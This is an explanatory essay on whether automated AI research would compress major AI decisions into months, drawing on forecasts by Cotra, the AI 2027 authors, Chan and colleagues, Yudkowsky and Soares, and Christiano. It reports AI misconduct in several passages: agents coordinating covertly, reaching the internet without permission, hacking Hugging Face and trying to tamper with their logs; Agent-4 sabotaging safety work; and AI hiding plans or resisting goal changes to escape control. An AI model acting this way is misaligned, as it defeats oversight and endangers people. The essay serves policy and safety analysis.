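# Automated AI Research and the Time Left for Strategic Decisions

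## What the claim says and the terms it uses

AI research automation means AI systems taking over the work of building better AI. Some researchers expect that once AI systems can do all of this work without people, years of AI progress will take months, and companies and governments will have to make their biggest decisions about AI within those months. If progress becomes ten times as fast, what used to take a year will take a little over five weeks, and what used to take a decade will take a year.

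Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a careful recent statement of this view in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. By an intelligence explosion they mean a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI itself, in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. They think this is possible, based on preliminary evidence, and warn that the chance to act may be lost once it begins. The warning goes beyond the forecast, because the time left for decisions depends on how fast AI improves, what the technology can do for those who hold it, and how much they have already decided.

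A "speed-up" is how many times faster AI progress is than at a stated earlier pace. The choice of earlier pace matters. If progress this year is already twice as fast as last year, a tenfold speed-up on this year's pace is a twentyfold speed-up on last year's. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold of this kind that Anthropic has set itself, which is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one.

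"Progress" is the vaguer of the two terms. Software can improve by doing the same tasks with less computing or by doing tasks that no earlier system could do, and Chan and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to weigh these gains against each other. One common measure, the time horizon, captures only part of what people mean by progress. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

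### How AI research is done, and what automating it means

A piece of AI research starts with an idea, such as a change to the training algorithm or a new source of data. Someone writes the code for it, designs an experiment, analyses the result and decides what to try next. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) lists much the same steps. Experiments need compute, meaning computer chips and time on them, so researchers usually test an idea on small models first and extrapolate the results to large ones. Ideas that pass these tests go into a training run, in which the company trains a new model at full scale. The longest runs can last three months or more. Further work on the finished model, such as fine-tuning it or giving it better tools, takes much less time.

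Much of this is software engineering. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, cites this as the basis for expecting automation soon, since AI systems already write software well. AI companies also have full access to their own workflows, and many research tasks have a clear measure of success.

AI research is only partly automated today. According to the *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas of their own. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026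 to 26% in August. Even so, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

Full automation is the point at which AI systems can do all of the work without people, including choosing what to work on. Many degrees of partial automation come before it. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026) reports on a five-level scale by researchers in China, which runs from people leading development to an AI system improving the way it improves itself. Ball doubts that automation will "happen" as one recognisable event, and expects most of it to take place out of public view.

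Sources use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" differently, which causes much confusion. The AI Security Institute uses it only for full automation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even to cases where people do almost all of the work. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) found the same split among the leading AI companies. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a company's research and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has started there.

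### The feedback loop

The idea that AI could speed up its own development dates back to at least the 1950s. Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set it out at least three times. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most later writers date to 1965. Good asked readers to suppose that a machine far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and described the first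 such machine as the last invention people need ever make. He added a condition, which later quotations often omit, that the machine be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

The argument depends on repetition. One AI system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. The philosopher David Chalmers restates the argument this way in *The Singularity*, where each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. The argument doesn't specify how long each round takes. If each took ten years, Good's chain would still lead to machines far more capable than people, but governments would have decades to think about it. Ord calls the time from one AI system to the improved system it helps build the "generation time". For the claim about lost decision time to hold, rounds must be short as well as successful.

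Good imagined a single machine outdoing every human mind. The present version of the argument relies at least as much on the number of AI researchers as on how capable each one is. As AI systems get better at research, they add to the effective research workforce, which then produces better systems that add to it further. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power alone could supply some 20 million researcher-days of work per day, though the true figure could be about ten times higher or lower. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate comes from two figures: OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write), and AI models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours in one set of research tasks. It assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need about as much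 computing power as current systems do. Software improvements compound the effect, because halving the computing power each automated researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many.

AI can also feed back into its own development through hardware, where the delays are much longer. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, compare feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. They guess at the odds that each loop, on its own, would keep progress accelerating once AI does all the work in it. They call these figures very rough, and the figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

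| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each round | Odds that the loop alone accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research at AI companies | Training a new model: about three months | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip and chip-equipment companies | Fitting new technology into factories and making a stock of new chips: many months | About 65% |
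| Chip production | All labour that builds and runs chip factories | Building new factories: years | About 80% |

The software loop is the fastest and, on these guesses, the least likely to sustain itself. It gets most of the attention because it will probably come first. The work is entirely digital, and a company can use an improved system for further research almost at once. A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration in AI progress driven by better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Some scientists reject the idea that AI could improve much through software alone. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can also enhance its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

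Davidson and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the software loop stalls. In one of their scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows, and further acceleration has to wait for chips and factories. In another, the software and chip-technology loops are both too weak, so progress starts at roughly its 2020–2024 pace and accelerates only as AI and robots expand chip production. The source of the acceleration affects who would hold power. A software explosion would favour whoever already owns the most chips and the best algorithms, which probably means the United States and possibly a single company. An explosion that needed new chip technology would give some influence to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which have much of the semiconductor industry, and one that needed new factories would spread power more widely.

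Replacing human researchers with a much larger AI workforce would speed up progress at first. The pace could then rise further, hold steady or fall back. Self-sustaining acceleration means progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Chan and colleagues treat it as necessary for a software intelligence explosion, though self-sustaining acceleration could still be too gradual to fit years of progress into months.

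### The window and the decisions inside it

The window is the time between full or nearly full automation of AI research and the arrival of AI systems too capable for people to steer. The researcher Ajeya Cotra has done much to develop the idea. Neither the start nor the end of the window is precise. Automation spreads task by task, so observers may disagree for months about whether the window has opened. AI systems could also become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before they surpass people in general, and people might then lose the ability to steer them in one field while keeping it in others.

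A strategic decision is a choice by a company or government that is hard to reverse and shapes who controls advanced AI, how fast it is built and on what terms. Setting a chatbot's price does not qualify, because the company can change it next week.

A company makes a strategic decision when it chooses whether to let its AI systems go on building their successors or to stop at some level of capability. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional but detailed forecast, has two endings that start from roughly the same premises, a "slowdown" and a "race". A government faces a strategic decision when it learns that a rival country is scaling up automated research and must choose whether to threaten the rival, bargain with it or try to outrun it. Governments must also decide together whether to bind themselves to common limits, and how to check that everyone keeps to them.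 In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted the G-20 group of large economies to agree a compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, but acknowledged that the world could not wait for that year's leaders' summit in November (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Good (1962) thought it desirable to eventually have only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

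### Five premises

The full claim, that automated AI research would force the major decisions about AI into a few months, breaks down into five premises.

1. AI comes to do nearly all AI research. This covers the parts that people still keep for themselves, above all setting the agenda and judging the results.
2. Progress then accelerates instead of fading. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and progress may also run into limits on compute, tasks that resist automation and training runs that take months. The premise requires the growing AI workforce to outweigh all of this. Part of the balance has a standard measure, the returns to research effort, or r, which is above 1 when growth in research labour outruns the rising difficulty of new ideas.
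3. The speed-up is large enough that years of progress take months. At twice the old pace, three years of progress take eighteen months. At ten times the old pace they take less than four.
4. The resulting systems confer so much power that choices about them are decisive. Chan and colleagues describe how this might come about: checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others, and a state might turn a modest lead in military research into an overwhelming one. (A lead is how many months a developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival.)
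5. Those choices can be neither settled beforehand nor put off until afterwards. If they could be settled beforehand, the window would be a time for carrying out plans. If they could wait, it would be a time for watching.

Not every premise depends on the one before it. For example, if automation raised the pace of progress fivefold in a single jump, years would still shrink to months even if the pace never rose again.

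The more important gap is between the third premise and the fourth. Suppose that AI does all AI research and that ten years of progress arrive in one. The new systems might be astonishingly good at mathematics and programming but still affect the world slowly, because drugs still need trials, factories still need materials and regulators still need convincing. Chan and colleagues raise this possibility and add that diffusion, the spread of a technology from its developers into general use, could help to preserve checks on power. Several companies and states might then have similar systems by the end of the year, and no choice they had made during that year would have settled who held power afterwards. The decisions would have kept roughly their usual timetable despite explosive AI progress.

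The fifth premise can fail even if the fourth holds. The systems could confer decisive power years after governments had agreed on the level of capability at which automated research must slow down and built the means to verify compliance. Much current policy advice aims at this. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to specify in advance the thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous, and argue that their preferred way of slowing it will be impossible without preparation now. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures early and activate them as evidence comes in. This advice makes sense only if governments can make at least some of the decisions before the window opens.

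Postponing a decision is harder to classify. A government that freezes AI development at some level of capability gains time for questions such as who should own the most capable systems and how to share what they produce. But the freeze is itself a strategic decision, and someone has to make it within the window unless it was arranged beforehand.

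## The case that the main decisions would fall within about a year

Nobody can measure the length of the window in advance, but Ajeya Cotra gave one of the clearest guesses in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when she was a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She said that if AI had fully or almost fully automated research at the leading AI company, the AI progress people had expected over the next 10, 20 or 30 years might take a year or two, or even six months. Society might then have 6, 12 or 18 months before "radical superintelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI much better than the best people at every intellectual task, and Cotra had in mind systems that could easily take over the world.

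Cotra didn't calculate these figures from a model. She argues more broadly, from very long-run economic history, that automation could make technology advance far faster than it has in living memory. The richest economies have grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years. Electricity, computers and the internet all arrived in that time without visibly raising the rate, so many economists expect AI only to sustain it. Cotra points out that growth was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC. On her account, it sped up because more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. AI systems and robots that could do all the work of making more AI systems and robots would complete a similar loop. This is a reason to take very fast growth seriously, but we can't infer from it whether the decisive period would last one year or ten.

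### What has to be true for the window to be usable

Cotra hopes that people would use the window to move AI labour from AI research to protective work, such as defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. That would work only if AI systems become very useful well before they become uncontrollable, and if the gap lasts at least six months or a year even if nobody slows down. If a system crossed some threshold and became superintelligent within days or weeks, people would have no time to respond and probably wouldn't notice until it was too late. People must also be able to see the window coming, which a company could prevent by keeping its best systems to itself.

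The order in which AI systems acquire abilities also matters. Cotra describes a case where they become brilliant at AI research but remain poor at everything else. People might then know they had six months left but have no AI system that could help with anything except building the next one. AI could also gain dangerous abilities before the matching protective ones, such as designing viruses before it can design countermeasures. AI companies can most easily train systems on tasks where success shows up quickly, so she expects AI to be better at writing a plan than at running thousands of people and robots for a year to carry it out. Work with long lead times, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, may therefore have to start before the window opens.

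People would also need to trust the work. An AI system that secretly wanted power would have reason to sabotage research on controlling AI, and Cotra argues that it would have much the same reason to sabotage biological defences or tools that help people reason better. Checking everything the systems produce would slow the work down, but people who skip those checks may give the systems the means to take over. Cotra is fairly optimistic that people could get useful work out of early systems they don't fully trust.

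Cotra thinks the plan would most likely fail because AI companies wouldn't make much effort to follow it. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might put only 100 of them on safety, because its competitors would be close behind. Other organisations could lose months to their own procedures. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee typically proposed a grant, which then passed through two to four layers of approval. She doubted this process could handle a decision to spend a billion dollars on AI labour at short notice.

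If one of these conditions failed, the period might be just as short, but people could do little during it, and their earlier decisions would be the ones that mattered. Cotra herself thinks 12 months is not enough and would prefer the transition to take 10 or 20 years.

### *AI 2027*, month by month

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI systems could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run the equivalent of many millions of researchers and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He expected the US government to become deeply involved by 2027 or 2028, and argued that a lead over China of a year or two, rather than a month or two, would leave time to deal with safety. His essays did much to spread the idea that a decade of progress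 could be compressed in this way, but they didn't describe that period week by week.

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its main characters work in the White House and at OpenBrain, an invented American company whose Chinese rival is DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the AI model that OpenBrain uses to speed up its research. DeepCent goes from about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 to two months behind by August 2027.

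OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027. Its new system, Agent-3, does the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed. Progress in algorithms becomes only about four times as fast as it would be without AI, because coding is just one part of research. In April the safety team has to judge whether Agent-3 has the goals the company tried to give it, since it will help train its successor. The tests are inconclusive and the company goes ahead. In May the president and his advisers agree that AI as capable as people is probably imminent, but disagree about what that means. They settle on tighter security, give OpenBrain two months to get security clearances for its staff, and don't inform America's allies.

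By June, algorithms are improving ten times as fast as they would without AI. Overall progress is only about five times as fast, because the supply of computing power is still growing at its usual rate. Researchers wake up each morning to another week's work done by the AI systems. In July OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public, after giving outside testers one week with it. Rival companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain already has the president's support. In August the White House draws up plans to seize other companies' data centres and to attack Chinese ones, and diplomats consider what an arms-control treaty for AI would look like. China has to choose between trying another theft, moving against Taiwan and seeking a treaty. Its approaches to American diplomats get nowhere.

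The next and central decision is whether to keep using Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any person. In September OpenBrain has it and is making a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging work on AI safety. They want to shelve it and go back to Agent-3, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. In October someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The government sets up a committee with the company, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. About a month passes between the warning and the vote, enough time at the scenario's pace for about four years of ordinary progress in algorithms.

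In November OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally, and the committee soon gives it more autonomy. China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses because America is winning. Superintelligence arrives in December, and the narrator says this was probably the last month when people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The AI systems don't kill most of humanity until 2030, but Eli Lifland, a co-author, put the scenario's point of no return in late 2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026).

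In the AI 2027 scenario, the characters have nine months between automated coding and superintelligence, and about four from August, when AI can do all AI research better than people. They have to make decisions in quick succession because each new system arrives before anyone has finished testing the last one, and because DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is always close enough to make delay look dangerous.

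In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. The company switches to a safer way of building AI and, with a lot of luck, uses its few months' lead to solve its problems. Lifland told AXRP that he and his colleagues had tried to write a version in which people had much longer, but struggled to come up with one that seemed realistic. This ending also settles who holds power. A co-author told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the oversight committee ends up in control because it decides what goals the AI systems have. Its members include company executives and, above all, the president.

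Lifland, who makes the strongest form of the claim, thinks a fast transition could include a moment when one government or company, or a small group of them, can decide what happens next. There might be countless AI systems later, but everything that followed would result from that choice.

A detailed story can show how this might happen without giving much evidence that it will. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their account of 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends, and warned that their uncertainty grows substantially after that. They thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. At least one very important decision in the story also falls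 before the window. OpenBrain's weak security lets China steal the model in February, which is part of the reason the committee has so little time in October.

### How the authors have revised their dates and speeds

The year 2027 was close to the single most likely year, but most of the probability lay later, and 2027 was never the whole team's central estimate. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts was 2028 when the scenario came out, and Lifland's median for automated coding was 2030.

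Their forecasts then moved later, and in 2026 moved partly back. AI Futures Project, the group that produced the scenario, published a new model in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that coding agents had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They defined the milestone as the point where an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

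These dates depended heavily on how time horizons would grow. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by a researcher at the non-profit evaluator METR, noted that changing one parameter could move automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially.

The AI Futures Project acknowledged the weakness in its next update and added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the project prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for automated coding at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four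 doublings, or about 21 months. If current uplift were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give about 44 months.

All three methods produced similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, though the same few people chose the inputs for each and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased. They later compared their scenario with actual events and found that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the pace they had described. At 75% of that pace, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027.

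The length of the window depends more on how quickly AI advances after it starts than on when it starts. Before the spring 2026 update, Lifland told AXRP that his median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, and his 80th percentile was ten years or perhaps a bit more. The scenario's nine months is much shorter than his median. The AI Futures Project has since changed its model so that a company has to train a new AI system before it can benefit from better software, which makes very fast transitions less likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland both expect a faster transition than the model predicts. Lifland's main reason is that the model leaves out how AI would help with chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

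All these forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, so they don't estimate how much time people would have if a government or company chose to slow down.

### The argument of Chan and colleagues

Chan and colleagues published their paper in September 2026. Besides Hinton and Bengio, the 22 authors include the philosopher Hilary Greaves, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They extrapolate recent growth in time horizons to tentatively suggest that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, but they don't tell a story or give a date for superintelligence.

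The argument rests on a feedback loop: a growing AI workforce builds better AI systems. Older technologies have had similar loops. Better chips, for example, run better software for designing chips, but people still did most of the work between one generation and the next. As AI takes over more of the research, each improvement in software speeds up a larger share of the process.

The central estimate of 20 million AI researchers assumes that OpenAI devotes all of its capacity for running models to them, leaving none for customers. Even a small fraction of that number would be far larger than the company's human research staff.

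At full automation, efficiency gains at their current pace could also enlarge the workforce a hundredfold over months or years, even without new chips. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

To gauge how much all these researchers would speed up progress, Chan and colleagues ask readers to consider the reverse. If today's human researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. This is suggestive, but losing nine-tenths of a research team may do more harm than a tenfold increase would do good, because extra researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for computing power. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed by September. That is comparable to 15 million people, close to the central estimate of Chan and colleagues, yet algorithms improve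 only about 50 times as fast. Chan and colleagues are more cautious still. In their illustrative calculation, based on central estimates of r, the pace of progress takes about a year and a half after full automation to rise tenfold.

They group the possible harms under three headings, each of which gives a different reason for making decisions early.

Dangerous capabilities could develop faster than society can adapt to them. In cybersecurity, where much of the work is digital, defenders and attackers might keep pace with each other. Biological defense is harder, because a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Even if AI sped up the design of both viruses and vaccines, defenders could still fall behind. A shorter transition would also leave countries less time to agree not to develop certain technologies.

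People could also lose control of the AI systems. As people do less of the research, they lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them, and a system with the wrong goals might pass those goals on to its successors. Chan and colleagues cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. About 1,200 of its AI agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident is good evidence that agents can escape the limits of a test, but much weaker evidence that they would deliberately corrupt the training of their successors.

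The last danger is that a few people or one state could escape the usual checks on power. Someone with secret access to the best systems might use them to persuade key officials. If AI took over important government work, a leader would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power. A state that expected a rival to gain a decisive military advantage might threaten to attack first, which would force both sides to decide before either had it.

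Chan and colleagues expect an unusually rapid series of decisions about training and deploying ever more capable systems. They want governments to start setting up legal and institutional safeguards now because this can take years, and they warn that "the window for action may close" once an intelligence explosion starts. Cotra describes a window that opens when AI automates AI research, because AI labour is then most valuable for protective work. The window Chan and colleagues describe may close at about that point, because governments will no longer be able to keep up. The two views are compatible if people use the year to carry out existing plans, but not if Cotra expects governments to design new laws or treaties during it.

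### Where the holders of this view differ

The estimates cover different periods, which makes them look more alike than they are.

| Source | Start of the period | End of the period | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Automated AI researchers | A decade's progress in algorithms | A year or less |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Automated coding | Superintelligence | Nine months |
| Cotra, speaking to 80,000 Hours | Full or almost full automation of AI research | Radical superintelligence | 6, 12 or 18 months |
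| Lifland, speaking to AXRP | Automated coding | Superintelligence | Median of two years, 80th percentile of about ten |
| Chan and colleagues | An intelligence explosion | Not specified | No estimate; years of progress in months or less |

Lifland's period starts earliest in the process, because companies could automate coding well before they automate the choice of what to research. If he is right, the window itself would be shorter than his two years.

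They also differ on how likely this is. Chan and colleagues say only that an intelligence explosion could happen, and allow that even highly capable AI might change the world slowly. Cotra calls a year the default once AI has automated AI research, but she thinks that automation is more likely in the early 2030s than in the next couple of years. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately, because Cotra drew on *AI 2027* and Tom Davidson's work in her interview, and Davidson is one of Chan's co-authors.

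Several of those co-authors also work for companies that are trying to automate AI research. They have seen internal evidence that outsiders haven't, which is a reason to listen to them, but their employers benefit when investors and governments believe that AI is about to become extremely powerful. Commercial interest probably doesn't fully explain their view, since the paper asks governments to consider mandatory reporting, outside audits and limits on how fast AI abilities may grow, all of which would constrain those companies. Most of the co-authors don't work for such companies, and neither did Cotra when she gave her estimate.

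Lifland gives another reason for concentrating on a short window. He considers slower transitions plausible, but finds them harder to analyse and less pressing, because people could deal with them later. That is a sensible way to decide what to prepare for, but it makes the attention fast scenarios receive a poor guide to how likely they are. He estimates an even chance that superintelligence comes more than two years after automated coding, and about a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or more.

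## The cases for no time at all and for many years

Some writers reject a window of months because they think AI could become uncontrollable within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to decide anything. Others reject it because they expect AI to change the world over decades. Much of this dispute is about "take-off", which AI Impacts, a research group, describes as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a take-off fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. On this scale, Cotra's window and the nine months of *AI 2027* are both moderate.

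### The case for a sudden jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for a sudden jump in a 2008 online debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He thought a single project's AI could improve its own design and get far ahead of everything else in weeks or hours rather than years. Hanson replied that growth usually comes from many small innovations across the whole economy. An AI with a clever new design would still need most of them, so he saw no reason to expect one project to outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson also expected the first powerful AIs to be uploaded human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that this looks less likely now, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, but Hanson's argument about growth doesn't depend on uploads coming first.

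Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, renewed the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page of the book's website titled *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they answer "probably". They argue that smooth improvement can have abrupt results, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.99 more on average, the reaction will have almost vanished after a thousand rounds, but at 1.01 it will have grown about 20,000-fold. Both reactions work the same way, and a little extra uranium is enough to turn the first into the second.

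Their main evidence that intelligence also has thresholds is human evolution. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger, and it grew in many small steps. Yet of the two species, only humans have reached the moon. AI models can grow by a factor of three or four very quickly. By an unofficial estimate, OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

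Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are. A modest increase in size might be enough to cross one, or AI might need a new architecture and ten years of research. They also concede that language and science may have been thresholds for our ancestors but might not be for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the start.

The researcher Steven Byrnes has a more specific reason to expect a jump. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that superintelligence will come from a new kind of AI that needs very little computing power to train. He thinks it might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research to turn a version that seems irrelevant into a superintelligence. A team of 30 people could do 30 person-years of work in a year. If automated researchers already existed in the numbers that Chan and colleagues estimate, they could supply that much labour in about a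 minute, though they would still have to wait for experiments. Byrnes acknowledges that his view is unusual.

If there is a jump, people have to make the major decisions beforehand, without being sure it is coming. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a bacterial colony that doubles every hour, which takes a day or two to become visible and then covers the whole dish within hours. Similarly, a government that waited until AI was slightly better than people at everything might have almost no time left. The last decision that mattered would have been to keep building more capable systems, which Yudkowsky and Soares think no government should allow.

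Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump, however. They divide AI development into Before and After the point at which AI systems can kill everyone or resist attempts to change their goals. Researchers can safely test their methods only Before, but the methods have to work After. They compare this to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to find out whether to give him a country. He might behave well in the town because he has no army there and the townspeople can stop him. In *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter adds that the gap between Before and After remains even if AI moves from one to the other continuously. A window of a year would then give people time for a lot of research but still only one real test of it.

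An alignment researcher (someone who tries to give AI systems the goals their developers intend) disagreed in the same discussion. The researcher expected companies to give each generation of AI systems bigger jobs, so systems with bad goals should cause visible and increasingly large failures well before any of them could kill everyone. In the book's story, an AI called Sable runs for 16 hours on 200,000 chips. The researcher didn't believe that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after a run like that. Other commenters replied that an AI capable of taking over would know not to reveal its plans early. Much therefore depends on whether bad goals would show up in systems that aren't yet capable of hiding them. Lawfare's review of the book lists what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

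People who expect a window of months can accept this argument about thresholds and still doubt that AI would cross them in days, because each round of improvement takes experiments and usually a new training run. This is a good objection to a jump that starts from today's language models, but it has less force against Byrnes's scenario, in which a new kind of AI would need little training.

Mathematics is perhaps the best recent evidence for thresholds. AI had been getting better at it for years, and then many results came suddenly. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in November 2026 that the advances of October alone had surpassed those of the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). But the surge still took weeks, and it shows only that steady gains in one skill can have sudden results.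 It is weak evidence about whether an AI could escape control in the same way.

### Gradual change that isn't slow

Christiano had been the leading critic of the idea of a sudden jump. He helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and later became head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. His 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* took up some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones.

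Christiano argued that a worse version of an invention is easier to build than a better one and usually has almost as much impact. He expected someone to build an AI that improves itself slowly and badly before anyone built one that does it very well, so weaker systems would transform the world before the strongest ones arrived. He thought that history mostly supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He also thought chimpanzees were a poor guide to AI progress, because evolution never selected them for their ability to do science, whereas companies try to make every AI system useful.

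Christiano also proposed calling take-off slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy grows by around 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double at that rate. So even a "slow" take-off would involve faster growth than the world has ever seen. It would also give decision-makers years of experience with weaker AI. Christiano imagined them dealing with superintelligence in a world that AI had already transformed, while he took his opponents to be imagining a world that still looked much like 2018.

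A gradual take-off could still be short. Tom Davidson's model, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, predicts that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The blog compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

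Several people doubt that the economy would give so much warning. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky expected ordinary economic growth followed by sudden catastrophe. Kokotajlo objects to the test itself in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that the point after which people can no longer change the outcome is what matters for decisions, and he thinks it will probably come before growth accelerates.

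So far, events have favoured this objection. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports that Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down. World output hasn't come close to doubling in the past four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, the take-off would be fast by Christiano's test. He gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance even when he was its best-known critic.

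Christiano gave his warning in three public lectures in Toronto that month. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) provides a transcript. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody, including the American president, could stop them. He thinks the odds would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the real odds are much lower because people won't go that fast, and stresses that any such number is subjective. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in two months he had raised his odds of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, based on data he considers weak.

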